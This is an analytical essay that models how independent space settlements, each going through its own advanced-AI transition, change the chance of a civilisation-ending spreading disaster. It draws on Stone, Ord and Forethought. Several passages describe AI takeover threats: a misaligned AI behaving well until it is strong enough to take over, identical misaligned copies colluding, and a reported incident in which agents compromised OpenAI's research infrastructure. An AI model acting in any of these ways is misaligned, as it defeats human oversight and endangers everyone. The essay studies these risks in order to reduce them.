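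If g is constant, a civilisation gets on average about 1/g settlement-centuries before a spreading disaster, where a settlement-century is one settlement existing for one century. If g is one in a million, that could be six settlements for about 17 million years or a million settlements for about a century. Expansion uses up the same expected total faster, which is one reason the safest number of settlements need not be the one that gives the future the most value.

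In Sotos's model, suppose a civilisation with a fixed number of dangerous actors has even odds of lasting 600 years. If that number instead grew by 1 per cent a year, the civilisation would have even odds of lasting only about 190 years. The same calculation applies to settlements if each carries a constant chance of starting a disaster that spreads.

For a lasting chance of survival, g has to fall quickly enough for the sum of n(t)·g(t) to be finite. The faster the number of settlements grows, the faster g has to fall. If the number grows with the logarithm of time, 1/t is slightly too slow, but 1/t² is fast enough. If settlements spread at close to the speed of light and their number grows as t³, even 1/t⁴ is too slow, but 1/t⁵ is fast enough. Between the tenth century and the hundredth, each settlement would have to become a hundred times safer to follow the 1/t² path under logarithmic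 growth, and a hundred thousand times safer to follow the 1/t⁵ path under t³ growth.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reaches the same condition for a whole civilisation, which has a lasting chance of survival only if its risk in each period eventually falls towards zero. The paper suggests this might happen because, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a planner who weighs consumption against safety will spend more on safety. Risk can then rise while a society is poor and inventive and fall once it is rich. If it falls fast enough, the society has a lasting chance of survival even though new technology keeps introducing dangers.

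This gives some reason to hope that g will fall, but the planner in their model decides for everyone. A self-governing settlement pays for all of its own precautions, while most of the people it protects live elsewhere. Settlements acting alone would therefore probably spend too little, and the shortfall would grow as more people depended on each of them. Stopping all growth would not solve the problem either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that permanent stagnation keeps the danger at its current level, so a civilisation that stayed on one planet would still have to make that planet steadily safer.

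In Ord's example of a fully settled galaxy, 100 billion star systems would together face as much spreading risk each century as one system would in 100 billion centuries. To keep the total at 1 per cent per century, each system's share would have to be about one in ten trillion (10^−13). Ord thought that getting humanity's risk down to 1 per cent per century within a few centuries might not be very hard, but he was less sure that one in ten trillion was possible at all. Even coordinated systems with good values can have accidents, and that risk also grows with the number of systems.

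He added that only the objective probability has to be this low. People do not need to be 99.99999999999 per cent confident that they have got it right. The same distinction limits the divergence result, because eventual loss is certain only if the danger is real and never fades. If there is a 30 per cent chance that some defence always works, so that no settlement could ever start a spreading disaster, then the chance of eventual loss from this cause is at most 70 per cent, however many settlements there are and however long they last.

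### Recurring hazards and one-time transitions

So far g has been a hazard that returns every century. Much of the worry about AI concerns the AI transition, which a society may go through only once. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the EA Forum, distinguishes two kinds of risk and attributes the distinction to Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, as the risk of an asteroid impact does. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The page gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise use building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of a transition risk.

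Let q₁ be the chance that the first settlement's AI transition goes wrong, q₂ the chance for the second, and so on. If failures always spread and each transition is a separate chance, the total risk is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

This formula does not include time. Thirteen settlements that each carry a 1 per cent risk have a combined 12 per cent chance of losing everything, whether they would otherwise last a thousand years or a hundred million. If each settlement faced the same 1 per cent risk every century, the thirteen would probably not last six centuries.

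A one-time risk makes settlement look much better over long periods, because people face the risk once and benefit from the protection in every later century. Suppose p is 10 per cent per century, q is 1 per cent per settlement, and all the settlements exist and go through their transitions at the start. The safest number of settlements is two for surviving one century, as it was when g was 1 per cent, and eight for surviving a million centuries, with a total risk of about 9 per cent. Two settlements would almost certainly be gone by then, because the 1 per cent chance of losing both to local disasters returns every century. Each tenfold increase in the period adds one settlement to the safest number. If g recurs at a constant rate instead, a longer period gives no such reason to add settlements.

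The one-time risk can still accumulate if people keep founding settlements that have to go through the transition for themselves. If each has the same q, the total risk approaches 100 per cent as the number of settlements grows. It stays lower only if later settlements learn from earlier ones quickly enough. For example, if the first has a 10 per cent risk and each new one has half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds about 19 per cent. Ord described a similar requirement for star systems that can each endanger the galaxy, where the risk would have to fall exponentially with every additional system. He thought this would be a huge challenge for a civilisation adding billions of systems within a few centuries.

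Resettlement protects against local disasters, but it could also turn the one-time risk of a spreading disaster into a recurring one. In Ord's model, each planet loses its civilisation about once in ten centuries and survivors from elsewhere restore it. If the new inhabitants bring a trustworthy AI, they may not need a second transition. If they start from scratch, each settlement has a 10 per cent chance per century of needing another transition. With q at 1 per cent, this adds a recurring hazard of about one in a thousand per settlement per century.

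An AI transition therefore gives less reason to predict eventual doom than a permanent hazard does, but it may give more reason to worry about the next few settlements, since q for a first attempt could be far higher than any plausible g for a settled, experienced society. If Stone is right that every new superintelligence is dangerous, both risks exist, and the total includes the transitions and a smaller g for every century afterwards.

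### One careless settlement

The settlements need not be equally careful. Ten settlements that each have a 1 per cent chance of a failed transition have a total risk of 9.6 per cent if failures always spread. Now suppose that one of them hurries and raises its own chance to 30 per cent while the other nine change nothing. The total becomes

1 − 0.99^9 × 0.70,

or about 36 per cent. If the nine careful settlements then made their own AI perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 30 per cent. Persuading the careless one to be as careful as its neighbours would bring it back to 9.6 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a careful settlement would do more for its own safety by helping a careless one than by improving its own precautions.

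For a given average risk, the total risk is higher when some settlements are riskier than others. The average risk among these ten settlements is 3.9 per cent, and if each had exactly that risk, the total would be about 33 per cent instead of 36. Sotos noticed the same effect among his actors, so he regarded his survival times, which assume equal risks, as the best case for a given average. In the extreme case, one actor sets out to end civilisation and is sure to succeed, however much restraint the others show.

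More settlements also make it more likely that at least one will be reckless. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being as reckless as the one in the example, the chance that at least one is that reckless is 40 per cent with ten settlements and 92 per cent with fifty.

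## Whether each settlement's AI transition is a separate chance

All these totals are calculated as if each settlement's risk were independent. But settlements might rely on the same researchers, face the same unknown facts about AI, or use the same AI. A hundred settlements could then amount to far fewer than a hundred separate chances of disaster.

### Dividing the same effort

The early objection that the danger depends on how many people work on AI, wherever they happen to work, is right if each project carries a small risk of its own. Suppose there are 1,000 projects, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of producing a misaligned, expansionist AI that destroys everyone. The total risk is

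1 − 0.9999^1000,

or about 9.5 per cent, whether the projects are all in California or each has its own moon. If ten settlements have a hundred projects each, each settlement has a risk of about 1 per cent, and the total is still 9.5 per cent.

Dividing AI projects among settlements may not divide the risk of an AI transition in proportion. If a planet had one government and a thousand projects, the first project to succeed might give that government an AI able to stop all the others. If the same projects were split among ten settlements whose governments could not stop one another, there might be ten transitions. Each settlement would probably reach its transition later, because it would have fewer researchers, but the delay would make the transition safer only if people used the time to reduce the risk. A settlement with a tenth of the safety researchers might be more likely to fail, unless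 the settlements published their findings.

Settlement could increase the total research effort. Settlements may eventually add people, and one participant in the 2012 discussions suggested that harsh surroundings speed up technology, as the Second World War did. But on both of these grounds, a crowded Earth would be just as dangerous as a settled solar system with the same amount of research. Only the weaker coordination of scattered groups is a reason to estimate the risk by counting governments instead of people.

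A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 projects are divided equally among the governments, and each government has a 5 per cent chance of being lax. A careful government always stops dangerous projects, but under a lax one, every project has a 1 per cent chance of destroying everyone.

| Governments | Projects under each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 28% |
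| 100 | 10 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 39% |

In every row, the expected number of projects that would end in disaster is one half. Under a single government, there is a 5 per cent chance that about ten projects would end in disaster together, and only the first disaster makes any difference. With more governments, the disasters are less likely to coincide, so the chance of at least one is higher.

Doubling the number of projects under a single government leaves the risk at 5 per cent, but adding a second government with 1,000 projects of its own nearly doubles it. Ord expected this pattern when he distinguished extra citizens from extra independently governed star systems. His reason, given in a comment under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, was that a single system might decide not to prioritise avoiding the risk.

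The model assumes that governments are lax independently of one another. If the same economic pressure made all ten lax or none of them, the total would go back to 5 per cent. In a footnote to the post, Stone attributes the independence of distant civilisations to the huge distances between them. Distance explains why they would decide separately, but people who do so often make the same choice for the same reasons.

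### Uncertainty that all settlements share

On 26 June 2025, Michael St Jules commented that Stone was probably treating events as more independent than he should. He cited David Johnston's *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, which describes the common mistake of extending a one-year forecast as if each year were independent. If a forecaster gives nuclear war a 5 per cent chance this year, this method gives only a 0.6 per cent chance of a century without war. But the forecaster is not sure that 5 per cent is right, and would lower the figure after forty peaceful years. Johnston's model, which allows for this learning, gives a 17 per cent chance of a peaceful century. With more realistic inputs, allowing for learning lowers the chance of war within the century from 76 to 57 per cent.

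The same reasoning works with settlements in place of years. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, meaning the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy everywhere, so that no transition ever fails, or hard everywhere, so that each transition has a 2 per cent chance of failing. The first settlement's risk is then 1 per cent. If failures always spread, the total risk with n settlements is

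½ × (1 − 0.98^n).

If there is a 50 per cent chance that no settlement is in danger from misaligned AI, and a 50 per cent chance that each settlement's AI transition has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, then each transition has a 1 per cent chance of failing overall. With 100 settlements, the chance of at least one failure is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the 1 per cent chances were independent. Adding settlements can never raise the total above 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that none is in danger.

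More extreme uncertainty has a larger effect. In each column below, the first settlement has a 1 per cent risk.

| Settlements | Independent chances of 1% | 50% chance that q is 2% everywhere | 10% chance that q is 10% everywhere | 1% chance that every transition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

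With ten settlements, the first two columns are almost the same. St Jules's objection therefore gives little reassurance to people planning the first few settlements, unless they think alignment is very easy or very hard. It is a much stronger argument against the claim that a large civilisation is almost certain to destroy itself.

For a given average risk per settlement, known differences in how careful settlements are raise the chance that at least one AI transition goes wrong, but that chance is lower if all settlements share the same risk and we are uncertain how large it is.

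*The value of moral diversity*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2026, provides another example. It considers "destroyers", powerful actors who would ruin everything if they could do so alone. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that anyone could. As a wild guess, it puts the share of destroyers among powerful actors between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, with each power of ten equally likely. On these figures, the chance of at least one destroyer is 31 per cent with 100,000 powerful actors, 56 per cent with a million and 80 per cent with ten million. If the share were known to be the average of that range, about one in 92,000, the chance would be 66 per cent with 100,000 actors and practically 100 per cent with a million. With shared uncertainty, adding actors still increases the danger, but each new actor adds much less.

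St Jules explained his point with two coins, one that always lands heads and one that is fair. Tails means disaster, so the longer the run of heads, the more confident we should be that we have the safe coin. Stone agreed that the objection was relevant and replied that a galactic civilisation needs the coin that always lands heads. If it had survived much longer than expected, it could be very confident that it had that coin. But it would have to distinguish it from a coin that lands heads 99.9999999 per cent of the time, and Stone was not sure how.

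This is a strong reply for a whole galaxy. A coin with a one in a billion chance of tails has a 37 per cent chance of landing heads a billion times in a row, so even that record would be weak evidence of safety. If 100 billion star systems each tossed such a coin once, about a hundred would get tails, and the civilisation would probably be gone before it could tell whether its coin could land tails. If only a hundred settlements each tossed it once, the total risk would be one in ten million, so they would have little need to know.

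Stone's reply also doesn't remove the upper limit, because his near-certainty of disaster assumes that the danger is real. He puts the chance that dangerous superintelligence is possible at 100 per cent, so the shared uncertainty in his case must come from other questions, such as how hard alignment is or whether defenders can always win.

Another commenter, Dan Keys, pointed out that "will probably doom" could mean either that more than half of the civilisations that grow very large destroy themselves, or that it is probably true that almost all of them do. He leaned towards accepting the first reading and rejected the second. In the example with a 2 per cent risk, where the limit is 50 per cent, either nearly all large civilisations would fail or none would, rather than half of them.

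### Copies of one AI

Settlements could also share a risk by running the same AI. Suppose ten settlements use copies of an AI that has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least one settlement has a misaligned AI is then 1 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent if each built its own AI with an independent 1 per cent risk. Stone wrote in a footnote to his 2026 post that if every star system ran the same program, they would all do roughly the same thing, so the probability of a galaxy-wide disaster would be very close to 0 or 1.

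But if the copied AI is misaligned, all ten settlements have a misaligned AI and none of them is left to resettle the others. Copying makes a failure less likely to occur anywhere, but more likely to occur everywhere. Which effect matters more depends on s, the chance that a failure in one settlement spreads to all. If the settlements build their AIs separately, the chance of losing everyone is

1 − (1 − qs)^n + (q(1 − s))^n.

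The first part, 1 − (1 − qs)^n, is the chance that at least one failure spreads. The last term is the chance that every settlement fails on its own and no failure spreads. If all the settlements run copies and a flaw is fatal wherever the AI runs, the chance of losing everyone is simply q, whatever the value of s. With ten settlements and q at 1 per cent, the results are:

| Chance that a failure spreads | Risk with ten separate AIs | Risk with ten copies |
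|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

Copying one AI to all n settlements is safer when s, the chance that a failure spreads, is greater than roughly 1/n. For ten settlements, that is a chance of about one in ten. People who find the weakest-link argument most convincing therefore have the most reason to want every settlement to run the same AI, while those who expect failures to stay local should want different designs.

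Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a guardian AI that every departing spacecraft would have to carry. The guardians would be more powerful than anyone in the star systems they watched. If they were all identical, a single bug would endanger every settled system. Using different designs would reduce this danger, but each additional design would make it more likely that at least one was flawed.

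A few designs might be safer than one or many. Suppose ten settlements are split equally between two independent designs, and a failed design has a 10 per cent chance of defeating the settlements that use the other. The total risk is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for ten copies of one design or ten separate designs. However, an AI that controlled five settlements would be a more dangerous attacker than an AI that controlled one. If that raised its chance of victory to 50 per cent, two designs would be no safer than one.

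The calculation also assumes that the two designs fail independently, but two teams that learned from the same textbooks and trained their AIs on similar data could easily make the same mistake. Identical misaligned AIs might also help one another if they had the same goal. If one settlement's copy failed a little later than the rest, the nine other copies could help it act against that settlement.

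Copies of an AI also share weaknesses that outsiders could exploit, so a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the others. Stone worried in 2025 that a society devoted to a single goal would lose the variety that protects it against different threats, and could be very vulnerable to a particular one, such as an advanced computer virus or an evil superintelligence. Settlements that use copies of the same AI therefore share this risk as well as the risk that the AI is misaligned.

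### What a later settlement can learn

A later settlement might copy only the method a neighbour used to build its AI, or learn only that somebody had succeeded, rather than take the AI itself.

When failures are rare, settlements learn little from news of each other's transitions alone. In the example, alignment is equally likely to be easy everywhere or hard everywhere, and if it is hard, each transition has a 2 per cent chance of failing. Ten successful transitions raise the chance that alignment is easy from 50 to 55 per cent, which lowers the next settlement's risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. After a hundred successes, the risk is still about 0.23 per cent. These successes help people estimate the danger, but if alignment is hard, the next settlement still has a 2 per cent chance of failing. A transition may also only appear to have succeeded, because a misaligned AI could behave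 well until it was strong enough to take over.

Later settlements can reduce the danger itself by reusing a method or a finished AI. Suppose the first transition has a 10 per cent risk, and failures always spread. If nine later settlements start from scratch with the same risk, the total risk is 65 per cent. If all nine use copies of the first AI, it is 10 per cent. If each later settlement has a one in ten chance of starting from scratch, the total is about 18 per cent. These exceptions add up as the number of settlements grows, and with 99 later settlements instead of nine, the total rises to 67 per cent.

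A settlement might be unable or unwilling to copy an AI developed elsewhere. A government that saw AI as a source of power might keep its methods secret and hide its failures and near misses. Others would then repeat its mistakes. Settlers might also distrust an AI whose makers had interests of their own, especially if those makers could send it new instructions.

Values may also drift apart. Forethought expects star systems to diverge slowly from their parent civilisations through cultural change, but divergence could begin within the solar system. In the comments under his 2025 post, Stone recalled Deudney arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return for space expansion, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and Earth could not control what it did. An AI that served the first settlers well might seem oppressive to their great-grandchildren, who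 could replace or retrain it.

Even if settlements start with the same AI, each separate retraining is another chance for misalignment. Suppose ten settlements start with copies of a trustworthy AI, and each retrains its own copy once a decade. If each retraining has a one in a thousand chance of making the AI misaligned, the chance that this happens at least once in a century is about 9.5 per cent, almost the same as the risk from ten separate transitions at 1 per cent each. The settlements could reduce this risk by testing every change together, but they would then have to agree on the changes, and one bad update could reach all of them.

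Distance makes it harder to keep the copies the same. Forethought suggests that if anyone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, all the guardian AIs should be told so they can watch for it. A message takes minutes to reach Mars but years to reach the nearest stars. Until it arrives, the distant copies would work from old information and might make changes of their own.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that settlements would never become separate actors. Humanity would almost certainly have a superintelligence governing its physical surroundings before it had an interstellar civilisation, the commenter wrote, and this governance would expand with the colonies. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before superintelligence arrived. A later ship could probably catch up with the settlers, but they might refuse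 to let an AI govern them. If superintelligence does come first, the commenter's view seems reasonable for colonies that leave under its supervision. Any group that left earlier and refused to join would still go through its own AI transition.

### Converging values

Even settlements that build their own AIs might behave alike because they come to agree about morality. In 2026, Stone considered this one of the strongest reasons to be less worried. If moral realism is correct, meaning that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, advanced civilisations may discover the same ones. He also thought that evolution, incentives to cooperate or similarly designed AIs could make their values converge even if there are no moral truths. It would be enough for them to agree not to do things that might destroy everyone.

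Shared values would help most with deliberate destruction, since a civilisation that shared its neighbours' values would be less likely to decide alone that everyone should die to end suffering. They would help less with misaligned AI, because its makers do not intend what it does and could make a technical mistake even with excellent values. Shared values might make the settlements more patient and more willing to share research, which would lower q, but each settlement that built its own AI would still risk misalignment.

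Moral agreement might come too late to prevent the first accidents. Stone was writing about sufficiently advanced civilisations, whereas a settlement goes through its AI transition before it has superintelligent help with moral questions. Agreement could also spread a mistake if similarly designed AIs led every settlement to the same wrong conclusion.

On 19 June 2025, a commenter called OscarD pointed out that Stone's argument for inevitable disaster relies on the risks from different star systems being roughly independent. Making the systems more alike would therefore be a good solution, he said, but it might be bad for liberalism and for the variety of ways people could flourish. He wondered whether security simply requires some conformity.

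If all the settlements agreed early on one set of values, one drawback would be losing new moral ideas. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be wrong, but a few may be real advances. A mistake in the shared values could also last a very long time because nobody would be left to challenge it.

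In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought argues that disagreement among powerful people improves their thinking about values, and that most of this gain comes from having ten to a hundred powerful people instead of one. Its best guess, on its models alone, is that the ideal number is between 10,000 and a million, if these people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. In the model that includes destroyers, adding more people stops helping at about 10,000. Forethought warns that these figures depend heavily on guesses and suspects the true ideal is higher.

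These are numbers of people, and one settlement could contain all of them, so moral variety does not require many governments that each build their own AI. A hundred settlements could also live in very different ways while using the same methods to keep AI under control. But an aligned AI pursues the goals its makers intended, so a settlement with different goals may want to change the part of the AI that made it safe to copy.

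## Whether settlements will exist before advanced AI does

A settlement goes through its own first AI transition only if it exists before someone else has a finished AI to give it. The number of first transitions therefore depends on whether self-sustaining settlements or advanced AI comes first. Advanced AI could arrive before any settlements exist, when few people live in space and they still depend on Earth, or after many settlements have become independent.

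### How many first transitions there would be

If advanced AI comes before any settlement, only Earth has to make a first attempt at building it. Several companies and governments may each build such an AI, but their combined risk is Earth's q₁, which would be the same if nobody ever left the planet.

In the second case, people already live on the Moon or Mars when AI arrives, but they rely on Earth for medicines, spare parts and computer chips. Such an outpost isn't yet a settlement, because it can't sustain itself. It offers hardly any protection, since an AI that took over Earth's industry could kill everyone in the outpost by ending the supply flights. It could still add some risk. Suppose Earth's transition has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everyone, and each of five outposts has a 2 per cent chance of building an advanced AI. If 20 per cent of those AIs would cause a disaster that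 spreads, the total risk rises from 10 per cent to 11.8 per cent.

In the third case, there could be as many first transitions as there are settlements. There would probably be fewer, because the first settlement to succeed could offer its AI to the others. Suppose n settlements working alone would finish at random times over a period of W years, and the others need L years to receive the first successful AI, check it and adopt it. If L is well below W, the average number of first transitions is about

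1 + nL/W.

With twenty settlements and a period of fifty years, there would be three transitions if adoption takes five years and eleven if it takes twenty-five. If each transition has a 1 per cent chance of failing and failures always spread, the total risk is about 3 per cent with five-year adoption and 10 per cent with twenty-five-year adoption, compared with 18 per cent if all twenty settlements work alone. Within the solar system, a radio signal takes hours at most, so almost all of the adoption time, L, would be spent on checking and persuasion. Between stars, the signal alone could take years or decades.

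Some people have hoped that early settlement would make the first transition to advanced AI safer. A colony could attract unusually capable people and design its institutions from scratch, and might then agree on safety more easily than rival groups on Earth. But the people who build AI may not want to live on Mars, and a new town on Earth could bring them together for much less money. A careful colony would also have to build its AI early enough to help careless groups; otherwise it only adds its own smaller chance of failure to theirs.

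### Chips, power and people

If training an advanced AI takes roughly 10^26 operations, and each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, an outpost with ten thousand chips could finish in about 290 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, the chips would draw 14 megawatts, more than a hundred times what the International Space Station's solar panels supply. The servers might weigh around 200 tonnes, which is a few loads for a very large rocket. An outpost could therefore import the chips long before it could make them, and a lack of power might delay training for longer than shipping would.

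Developers also do a great deal of work before the final training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company uses AI in its own research, reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI labour for each day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI labour a day at list prices. OpenAI also expects computing power to limit progress more as other bottlenecks disappear. A few hundred engineers starting from nothing on Mars would be competing with laboratories that already have the earlier research, the AI labour and the computing power.

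Settlers would not need to develop AI from scratch, because a trained model is a file that somebody can send by radio. The first AI transition away from Earth would most likely come from settlers who modified a copy of an Earth model and ran it on imported chips. As long as they needed those chips, Earth could slow them down by refusing to sell more.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, may put a lot of computing power in space before anyone settles there. According to 钛媒体's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, a Chinese news report from July 2026, SpaceX plans to launch its first AI satellites in 2027 and deploy them on a large scale over the following two years. In August, Musk also told investors about plans for satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). As long as a company on Earth owns and controls this equipment, its risk should be counted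 as part of Earth's. That would change if a self-governing lunar town took over the factories, especially if they made chips as well as satellites.

### The timetables in late 2026

Starship, Musk's rocket for the Moon and Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. It released its satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety (AP, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). It must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars, according to Jones (*SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026).

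In July, Musk expected to land people on both the Moon and Mars within five years, to have a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten, and to have thousands of people on Mars within ten to twelve. He hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the lunar base, but admitted that this figure was outlandish when only a dozen or so people had ever been to the Moon (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

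By December, Musk's plan for Mars had slipped. In IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026), a Chinese report on a new interview, he predicts a first, uncrewed Mars landing in five to six years. Five months earlier, he had expected people to be on Mars by then. He still saw a considerable chance of landing people on the Moon by the end of 2028.

Median forecasts put the first crewed trip beyond the solar system more than two centuries away. In June 2025, Stone quoted a median forecast of 2248 from the forecasting site Metaculus for the first interstellar mission, with a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2116 and a 25 per cent chance that it happens after 2500. On Metaculus' *When will a crewed spacecraft enter interstellar space for the first time?*, the median of 142 forecasters had earlier been almost the same, at 2244. Both figures predate the AI results of 2026, so forecasters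 may have changed their estimates since. They also concern a crewed ship leaving the solar system, which is much easier than founding a settlement around another star.

| Milestone | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher at OpenAI | March 2028 | Company target, September 2026 |
| People land on the Moon in Starship | End of 2028 | Musk, December 2026 |
| Starship lands on Mars with nobody on board | 2031 or 2032 | Musk, December 2026 |
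| Self-sufficient city on the Moon | 2036 | Musk, July 2026 |
| Thousands of people on Mars | 2036 to 2038 | Musk, July 2026 |
| First people in interstellar space | 2248 | Metaculus median, June 2025 |

The lunar city is the only item in the table that might be a settlement, and only if "self-sufficient" means that it could carry on without Earth and govern itself.

The date for an automated researcher is also a company's target, but there is outside evidence that AI research is speeding up. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, studied one of the leading AI companies in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate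 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The success rate of OpenAI's agents on researchers' tasks also generally rose between January and July 2026, at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* post in November, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They still fail 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026)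 reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, might be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

Even without that extrapolation, AI looks likely to come first. The Moon would have a real settlement before Earth has advanced AI only if AI took at least another ten years and Musk kept to his schedule. Having many independent settlements first would require a much longer delay. That could still happen if people stopped developing advanced AI for a century or two but went on settling space. When the pause ended, many governments would be able to make a first attempt at building advanced AI, as the weakest-link argument describes.

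The chance that settlements will exist before advanced AI limits how much risk they can add through first attempts. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that AI comes before any settlement and a 5 per cent chance that ten independent settlements come first. If every transition to advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of failing and failures always spread, the risk is 10 per cent in the first case and 65 per cent in the second. The overall risk is then 12.8 per cent, only 2.8 points higher than it would be without settlements.

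### The first ship or the finished civilisation

This is close to the objection from the LessWrong commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* who thought a superintelligence would govern humanity's expansion from the start. The commenter argued that it would have plenty of time to develop every important technology before an interstellar civilisation existed, so nobody in that civilisation would be able to start a disaster. A commenter on the EA Forum version of the post gave a reason to expect AI to come first, arguing that building an AI that can develop space is much easier than going there without one, and that AI is advancing so fast that rogue spacefarers would have very little time to get out of reach.

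Stone agreed that superintelligence would exist before an interstellar civilisation did, but thought the objection overlooked the earlier decision that would make such a civilisation inevitable. That point may come when the first colonising ship leaves. He expected "transformative" AI, which would set off explosive technological growth, to arrive before superintelligence. In between, people might be able to send settlers to another star before anything was in place to govern them.

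A ship that left in that interval would probably carry some of the AI that had helped build it. That AI would be good enough to design a starship, but would lack any safety work done on Earth afterwards. If the crew kept improving it on the way, they would go through the most dangerous part of an AI transition years away from any help. Stone's reply therefore describes a real weak link, but it requires people to build and launch a settler ship during the interval, which may last only a few years if AI research keeps accelerating.

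Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. On Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will another spacecraft have overtaken Voyager 1*, 28 forecasters gave a median probability of 3 per cent. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the most distant spacecraft, about 170 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. A ship that left two years after AGI and passed it three years later would have to average about 300 kilometres per second, nearly eighteen times Voyager's speed. The forecast is evidence against interstellar travel soon after AGI, but it has little bearing on Mars, which existing rockets can reach in months.

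Stone also conceded that a later ship could almost certainly catch up with an early one. The nearest star is about 4.25 light years away, so settlers travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would need 425 years to get there. A ship that left fifty years after them at 10 per cent of the speed of light would overtake them in less than six years. In general, if the star is D light years away and the two ships travel at fractions v₁ and v₂ of the speed of light, the second ship arrives first as long as it leaves within

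D × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

years of the first. In the example, that is about 380 years. If the settlers travel at 10 per cent of the speed of light and their pursuers at 50 per cent, it is only 34.

The concession is therefore most convincing for the slow ships that people could build soon. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) describes a proposal to send a first payload to another star at about the speed of Voyager. At that speed, reaching the nearest star would take some 75,000 years, and almost anything launched later would overtake the payload. But Stone worried about a ship built with the help of transformative AI, which would probably be fast, and the better the AI, the less time others would have to catch the settlers.

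Catching up with the first settlers would also not solve the problem if they refused to cooperate. Stone thought they would probably accept an invitation to join a common system of government, partly because they were unlikely to move on to the next star soon. But he allowed that a star system might at first be defence-dominant, meaning that a defender tends to beat an attacker with equal resources. In that case, it would be hard to force the settlers to join. His personal preference was to avoid all interstellar travel until these problems were solved.

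The commenters assume that whichever AI comes first will go on to govern everyone, which is a weakness in their objection. Earth could instead finish its transition with several powerful AIs serving rival governments, and each government could then send out its own settlers. AI would have come first, but there would still be no single authority to expand along with the colonies. *The current era is the only chance of setting up game rules*, an online discussion, argues that rules can only be set now because people will later be too dispersed to agree on any. If that is right, any overseer meant to travel with the settlers has to be ready before they leave.

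### Building advanced AI again

Settlers who leave with a trustworthy AI may later build a different one because they want a more capable system or their values have changed. The second attempt should be safer than the first because the existing AI can help. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, and such a researcher could check a new design before anyone ran it.

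Experience with earlier models has not made new ones safe so far. In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it found preliminary evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. If a settlement restricted one dangerous line of research, its chips might likewise go to work that the rules did not yet cover.

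The remaining risk can be written as a product. Let a be the chance per century that a settlement builds a new advanced AI from scratch, w the chance that this AI is misaligned and expansionist, and s the chance that the disaster spreads despite the AIs that other settlements already have. Each settlement's chance per century of starting a spreading disaster is then

g = a × w × s.

A first success should lower a, w and s. Settlers who already have a good AI have less reason to start again, more help if they do, and neighbours who can defend themselves. If a is 10 per cent, w is 1 per cent and s is 10 per cent, g is one in ten thousand. With a hundred settlements, the total risk is about 1 per cent per century. Over roughly a thousand years, these later attempts would add as much risk as a first transition with a 10 per cent chance of failure.

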